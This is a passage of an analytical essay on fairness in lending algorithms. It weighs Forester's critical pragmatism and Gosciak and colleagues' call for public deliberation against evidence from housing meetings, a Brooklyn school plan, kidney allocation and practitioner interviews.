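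The disagreement in the survey was partly about facts. Lima and colleagues asked participants which groups they considered historically marginalised. Around 82 percent named racial minorities, 23 percent women (or, occasionally, men), and 16 percent people on low incomes. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to name racial minorities, and in the bail study white participants were less likely to do so than others. Historical records and wealth data are relevant to who is right. If two people disagree about an affirmative algorithm because only one thinks that Black applicants have faced discrimination, evidence could in principle bring them closer.

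Participants who first read two paragraphs about past and continuing discrimination in hiring or bail gave ratings that did not differ significantly from those of other participants. This might mean that the dispute is about values, or it might be because the paragraphs did not name any groups, so readers could accept every sentence and still picture different victims. Lima and colleagues point to earlier research in which personal experiences bridged political divides better than facts did.

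Criterion 3 makes one claim about who may judge and another about truth, and the survey supports only the first. Many philosophers believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, and a survey cannot refute this view. Unlike a chemist testing the structure of a compound, a lender cannot check its answer by a method that all the parties would accept. It still needs a way to make a decision that people can tolerate, whether or not a correct answer exists.

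The criterion also allows some firm answers. Nearly everyone can reject a model that is worse for both the lender and the applicants. In the survey, people of all political leanings condemned software that favours the already privileged, though liberals did so more strongly. People disagreed most about how far to go in making up for past harm, a question the studies of mortgage records did not settle either.

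### From the reflective to the deliberative practitioner

Critical pragmatism is John Forester's account of how planners should act amid such disagreement. It draws on the American pragmatists, above all John Dewey, who thought people should treat their beliefs as hypotheses and revise them in light of experience.

Forester built on the work of Donald Schön, who described in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) how architects, therapists and other professionals handle cases that their textbooks do not cover. The practitioner frames the problem and acts on that framing. The situation then produces unexpected results, which Schön called "backtalk", and the practitioner may frame the problem differently. Over a career, the practitioner builds a repertoire of cases to draw on when a new one looks partly familiar.

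Suppose a bank's analyst finds an adverse impact ratio of 0.75 and assumes that one of the model's inputs is the cause. The analyst removes the input and retrains the model, but the ratio hardly changes. The analyst then looks through the rejected applications and notices that many have very short credit files. The problem now looks like missing information, so the analyst next tries adding rent payments.

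Forester thought Schön's practitioner was too solitary. The analyst in this example reframes the problem using only what the bank has on file. A tenants' organiser might know that many local renters pay in cash and so would not appear in rent records, or that people with short credit histories often give up before they apply. In *The Deliberative Practitioner* (1999), Forester describes planners who learn in groups of people who disagree.

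Deliberation in this sense requires more than participation. A company that interviews 30 customers one at a time has let them participate, but the customers haven't heard or answered one another, and none of them has had a reason to reconsider their views.

The approach is "critical" because it also takes power into account. Who holds authority affects which descriptions of a problem sound plausible, as when city officials labelled neighbourhoods "blighted".

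### The four recommendations

Gosciak and colleagues turn this theory into four pieces of advice for people who build algorithms:

- **Reflect while acting.** Practitioners should treat fairness work as improvisation and update their beliefs as they try different approaches. Equations and formal definitions remain useful as tools for experiment, but not as fixed truths.
- **Deliberate in public meetings.** Organisers should present these meetings as discussions rather than debates, and use informal rituals to build trust. They may hold one meeting or hundreds, as long as the people affected really take part.
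- **Listen critically and negotiate creatively.** Practitioners should notice what people leave unsaid, question those who claim authority as experts or ask others to trust them, and avoid assuming that a conflict has no way out.
- **Share practice stories.** These are long first-hand accounts, only lightly edited, of how somebody handled a difficult case. Forester collects them by asking practitioners how they did something rather than why.

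A project with activists who record killings of women illustrates the third recommendation. The activists had to read many violent news reports, which software could have sorted. But they also wanted to honour each victim and avoid a rigid definition of the crime. The researchers could have concluded that machine learning was unsuitable, but they and the activists agreed on a system that emails alerts about possible cases and leaves the activists to decide which ones count. This was a good compromise, but the two sides had similar aims from the start, so it is weak evidence of what negotiation can achieve between a bank and its critics.

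### What would change in mortgage lending

Federal agencies mostly consult the public on lending by publishing a proposal, inviting written comments, and reading them before deciding whether to withdraw, change or keep the proposal. Gosciak and colleagues consider this too detached, because a banker and a housing advocate can each send a letter without having to answer the other.

Gosciak and colleagues would bring the trade associations of banks, mortgage lenders and credit unions into the same listening sessions as community groups and advocates. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, has moved in this direction by proposing stakeholder forums and listening sessions on its new credit score requirements. Gosciak and colleagues think open discussion might have led the parties to accept simple reforms sooner, such as counting rent payments in credit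 scores.

This is plausible for rent payments, because lenders, tenants and regulators could all gain from better information about who repays. It is less plausible for the 2026 change to Regulation B, which the CFPB based on its reading of the statute and adopted despite mostly hostile comments. An agency that has already settled on its reading of a statute can disregard what it hears at a listening session as easily as it can disregard written comments.

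Written comments also have advantages that the recommendation leaves out. A nurse who works nights can send one, and US courts can overturn a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection in the record. A small discussion may leave no such record. Agencies would do better to add meetings to the comment process than to replace it.

### Who speaks about new housing

Researchers have a lot of evidence on what happens when officials hold public meetings about housing. In Massachusetts, planning and zoning boards review projects that local rules do not automatically allow, and residents may speak for or against a project. Many towns record the speakers' names and addresses, so researchers can identify them.

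Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2018), in *Who Participates in Local Government*, coded thousands of comments from public meetings on housing development and matched the speakers to voter records. The data covered meetings from 2015 to 2017 in 97 cities and towns outside Boston, and every project with more than one home, according to Route Fifty's *‘Troubling’ Findings on Who Speaks Up About Housing Development* (2018). Speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, male, longtime residents, homeowners and regular voters in local elections. They overwhelmingly opposed new housing, far more than the general public did, and only 14 percent spoke in favour.

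An obvious explanation is that attending is inconvenient. A parent who wants to support a block of flats may have to find a babysitter, travel to the town hall and sit through hours of other business. Boards moved their meetings online during the pandemic in 2020, which provided a rough test of this explanation.

Einstein, Glick and colleagues (2021), in *Still Muted*, studied online meetings in the same group of towns from March to September 2020. They matched 798 speakers to the voter file. The share of speakers who were white was 13 percentage points higher than among voters in general, the share over 50 was 22 points higher and the share who owned their homes was 25 points higher. These gaps were similar to those at in-person meetings. Of the online speakers, 13 percent supported new housing, 61 percent opposed it and the rest were neutral. A board would hear this mix from an evenly divided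 town only if opponents were almost five times as likely as supporters to speak.

Women at in-person meetings had tended to oppose projects, but online they were more likely than men to support them. Support was still low in every group the researchers examined, never exceeding 21 percent.

The pandemic makes the comparison imperfect. It hit renters and Black and Hispanic residents hardest and left many young parents without childcare, so these groups may have had less time for meetings than in a normal year. But protests over racial justice may have drawn some of them into local politics. The researchers conclude that inconvenience is probably not the main reason for the unequal turnout, and that officials and advocacy groups would have to mobilise people as well as make meetings easier to attend.

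These figures may also understate the imbalance. The voter file leaves out immigrants who cannot vote and anyone else who has not registered. It also leaves out most of the people with the strongest interest in a new building, those who would move into it from another town. They have no reason to follow the local planning board and may not yet know that they will need a home there, whereas the neighbours already know what they would lose, such as a view.

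Some housing scholars infer that states should override local zoning, which would give neighbours fewer occasions to object. Gosciak and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They could reply that a zoning hearing, where residents take turns addressing a board, is hardly deliberation. That is fair, and Forester's books are largely about how to run better meetings. But the reply makes the advice harder to test, because its supporters could say that any meeting that went badly was not deliberative enough. Rittel and Webber described the same kind of defence under criterion 9, where officials explain away a policy's failure.

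Public meetings about lending would probably attract a different crowd from meetings about housing. In housing, the burden of change falls on homeowners near a proposed building, while the burden of a stricter fairness rule in lending falls mainly on lenders, who have trade associations and paid staff to represent them. Rejected applicants are scattered across the country, and few of them know that a model's threshold affected the decision, so an open invitation might not bring them to a meeting.

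### A school plan and a kidney algorithm

Gosciak and colleagues' best example of public deliberation comes from Brooklyn's School District 15, once the second most segregated of New York City's 32 school districts. After advocates had campaigned for years, a working group of stakeholders held interactive workshops for families and teachers. The organisers provided childcare, food, transit passes and translation. The resulting plan replaced the district's selective admissions criteria with a lottery that gave priority to low-income students. By the 2022–2023 school year, the district ranked 19th for segregation.

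The lottery is the most likely direct cause of this improvement, and a city could impose a lottery without holding any workshops. The workshops may have helped by making the plan acceptable to parents who stood to lose from it, but there is no comparison district to show what would have happened without them. A district's rank can also improve because other districts become more segregated. The case also differs from housing because families with children in the district already had a stake in the outcome and a school to tell them about the meetings.

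David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how the American transplant system rewrote the algorithm that ranks patients waiting for a kidney. An early proposal gave great weight to how many years of life a transplant would add. This would have saved more years of life in total but given older patients fewer kidneys, and many people objected. The rules that took effect in 2014 use expected survival mainly to allocate the best fifth of the kidneys. They also count waiting time from the start of dialysis, which helps patients whose doctors were slow to put them on the list, a group in which Black patients were overrepresented.

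The kidney case resembles lending more than the school plan does, because the dispute was about what a mathematical model should maximise. Experts could calculate the years of life at stake under each proposal, and patients and doctors then argued about whether total years were the right goal. Probably no single party would have written the resulting rule.

It also took about ten years, during which patients waited under the old rules. Gosciak and colleagues cite the case to show how long such a process can take at the national level. Transplants have one national network that can adopt a rule for everyone. In mortgage lending, only Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and their regulator have close to that much reach, so a deliberative process would have the most effect there. A single bank could deliberate well about its own threshold and still be unable to sell the loans.

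### Criticisms of participation

Critics of participatory machine learning say that most projects merely consult people, on narrow questions and with little attention to power. For example, a company may ask users which of two designs they prefer after it has decided to build the product. Planners have known about this danger since 1969, when Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder by how much power citizens gained. Another complaint is that most published accounts describe a single project in depth, which makes it hard to know what would work elsewhere.

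Gosciak and colleagues accept these criticisms and propose deliberation as the remedy. But planning theorists have raised similar objections to deliberation. Critical pragmatism is close to communicative planning, which emphasises dialogue and consensus. Its critics say that it neglects structural power, treats Western ideas as universal, and assumes that planners are neutral and well-meaning and that consensus is desirable.

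Gosciak and colleagues respond to the first objection by saying that Forester has written about power throughout his career, though they concede that some readers think he says too little about its structural side. They do not try to rebut the other objections. They ask researchers to raise the same questions about algorithms and accept that approaches from political economy or critical theory may be more useful in some settings.

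The objection about consensus seems the most serious for lending. When talks fail, the existing model stays in use, so a lender that likes its model loses nothing by continuing to disagree. Upstart, for example, was free to reject its monitor's view of how much accuracy to give up, and they still disagreed when the monitor finished its work. A more skilful mediator might have found a compromise, but advocates would have been in a stronger position if a regulator had been ready to decide the matter after, say, six months of deadlock.

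An organiser can do more about unequal attendance, for example by choosing participants by lottery, as courts choose jurors, and paying them for their time. A lender or agency could draw names from last year's applicants, including those it rejected. This would prevent the most determined opponents from filling the room, although the lender would still know far more about the model than anyone else there.

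### What an engineer can do alone

Gosciak and colleagues recommend reflection and practice stories for individuals, and say that an engineer can reflect while acting even without institutional support. Public meetings need the support of an organisation. Interviews with people in industry suggest that whether individuals can follow even the advice meant for them depends heavily on their employer.

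Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, interviewed 11 people at seven large technology companies who build recommender systems, the software that chooses which products, videos or jobs to show users. All of them spent 10 percent or less of their time on fairness. They already worked much as Schön describes, starting from hunches about where bias might lie, testing them, and revising their measures when users' behaviour surprised them. In a typical project they ended up with more than five new fairness measures.

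Schön describes practitioners building a repertoire from such experience, but these engineers often could not. About half had trouble reusing their organisation's earlier measures because colleagues had left code without explaining what it was for. One thought documentation was a good idea but did not know how specific to be. Practice stories could fill this gap if somebody finds the time to tell them, since a team can use them to explain why it dropped a measure as well as how it calculated one.

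The interviews date from 2022, and 11 people are too few to represent an industry. But in *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) report similar limits described by 21 fairness experts in universities and companies. The experts described three constraints: competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need to win support from leaders. Practitioners responded by "satisficing", Herbert Simon's term for accepting a result that is good enough.

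The lack of access directly affects deliberation. In *Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025), a dissertation that reports these interviews in more detail, one participant thought it would be ideal to ask users about fairness, but the company considered this too great a risk to its reputation, even if the users signed confidentiality agreements. Another participant's team set up test accounts to imitate people it could not reach, such as a nurse in Bangladesh. These accounts may reveal some faults in the software, but they give real users no chance to object to how the team has framed the problem.

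| Recommendation | What an engineer can do alone | What the employer or a regulator must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect while acting | Try more than one framing and record surprises | Time, and access to the results of fairness tests |
| Deliberate in public meetings | Suggest whom to invite | Money, invitations and a commitment to use the results |
| Listen critically and negotiate | Question colleagues' assumptions | Authority to change the model or accept a loss of accuracy |
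| Share practice stories | Talk to trusted colleagues | Permission to tell outsiders |

Lending makes several of these conditions harder to meet. Some lenders do not let engineers see the fairness results for the models they build, so the engineers get no backtalk on what they are trying to improve. Sharing stories is also risky, because an engineer who publicly described how an executive turned down a fairer model might supply evidence for a lawsuit against the bank. Even in the less regulated companies that Yan and colleagues studied, some participants worried about accidentally revealing confidential information.

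Lending also has an advantage over most of the technology industry, because lenders have had legal rules and regular examinations for decades. Black and colleagues note that recent proposals to regulate algorithms in other fields almost entirely lack this kind of supervision. The engineers Yan and colleagues interviewed found their companies' fairness teams hard to work with, because those teams usually arrived after launch and gave advice that was difficult to apply. They praised the lawyers much more, because the lawyers came in early and gave clear answers. One engineer said that working with the fairness team would be easier if it had equally clear guidelines.

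Regulators could also use examinations to support deliberation. An examiner might ask a lender which applicants and community groups it had heard from, what they objected to, and what the lender changed as a result. A lender could satisfy the first two questions by holding a single meeting and filing the minutes. The third answer would be harder to fake, because the examiner could compare earlier and later versions of the model.
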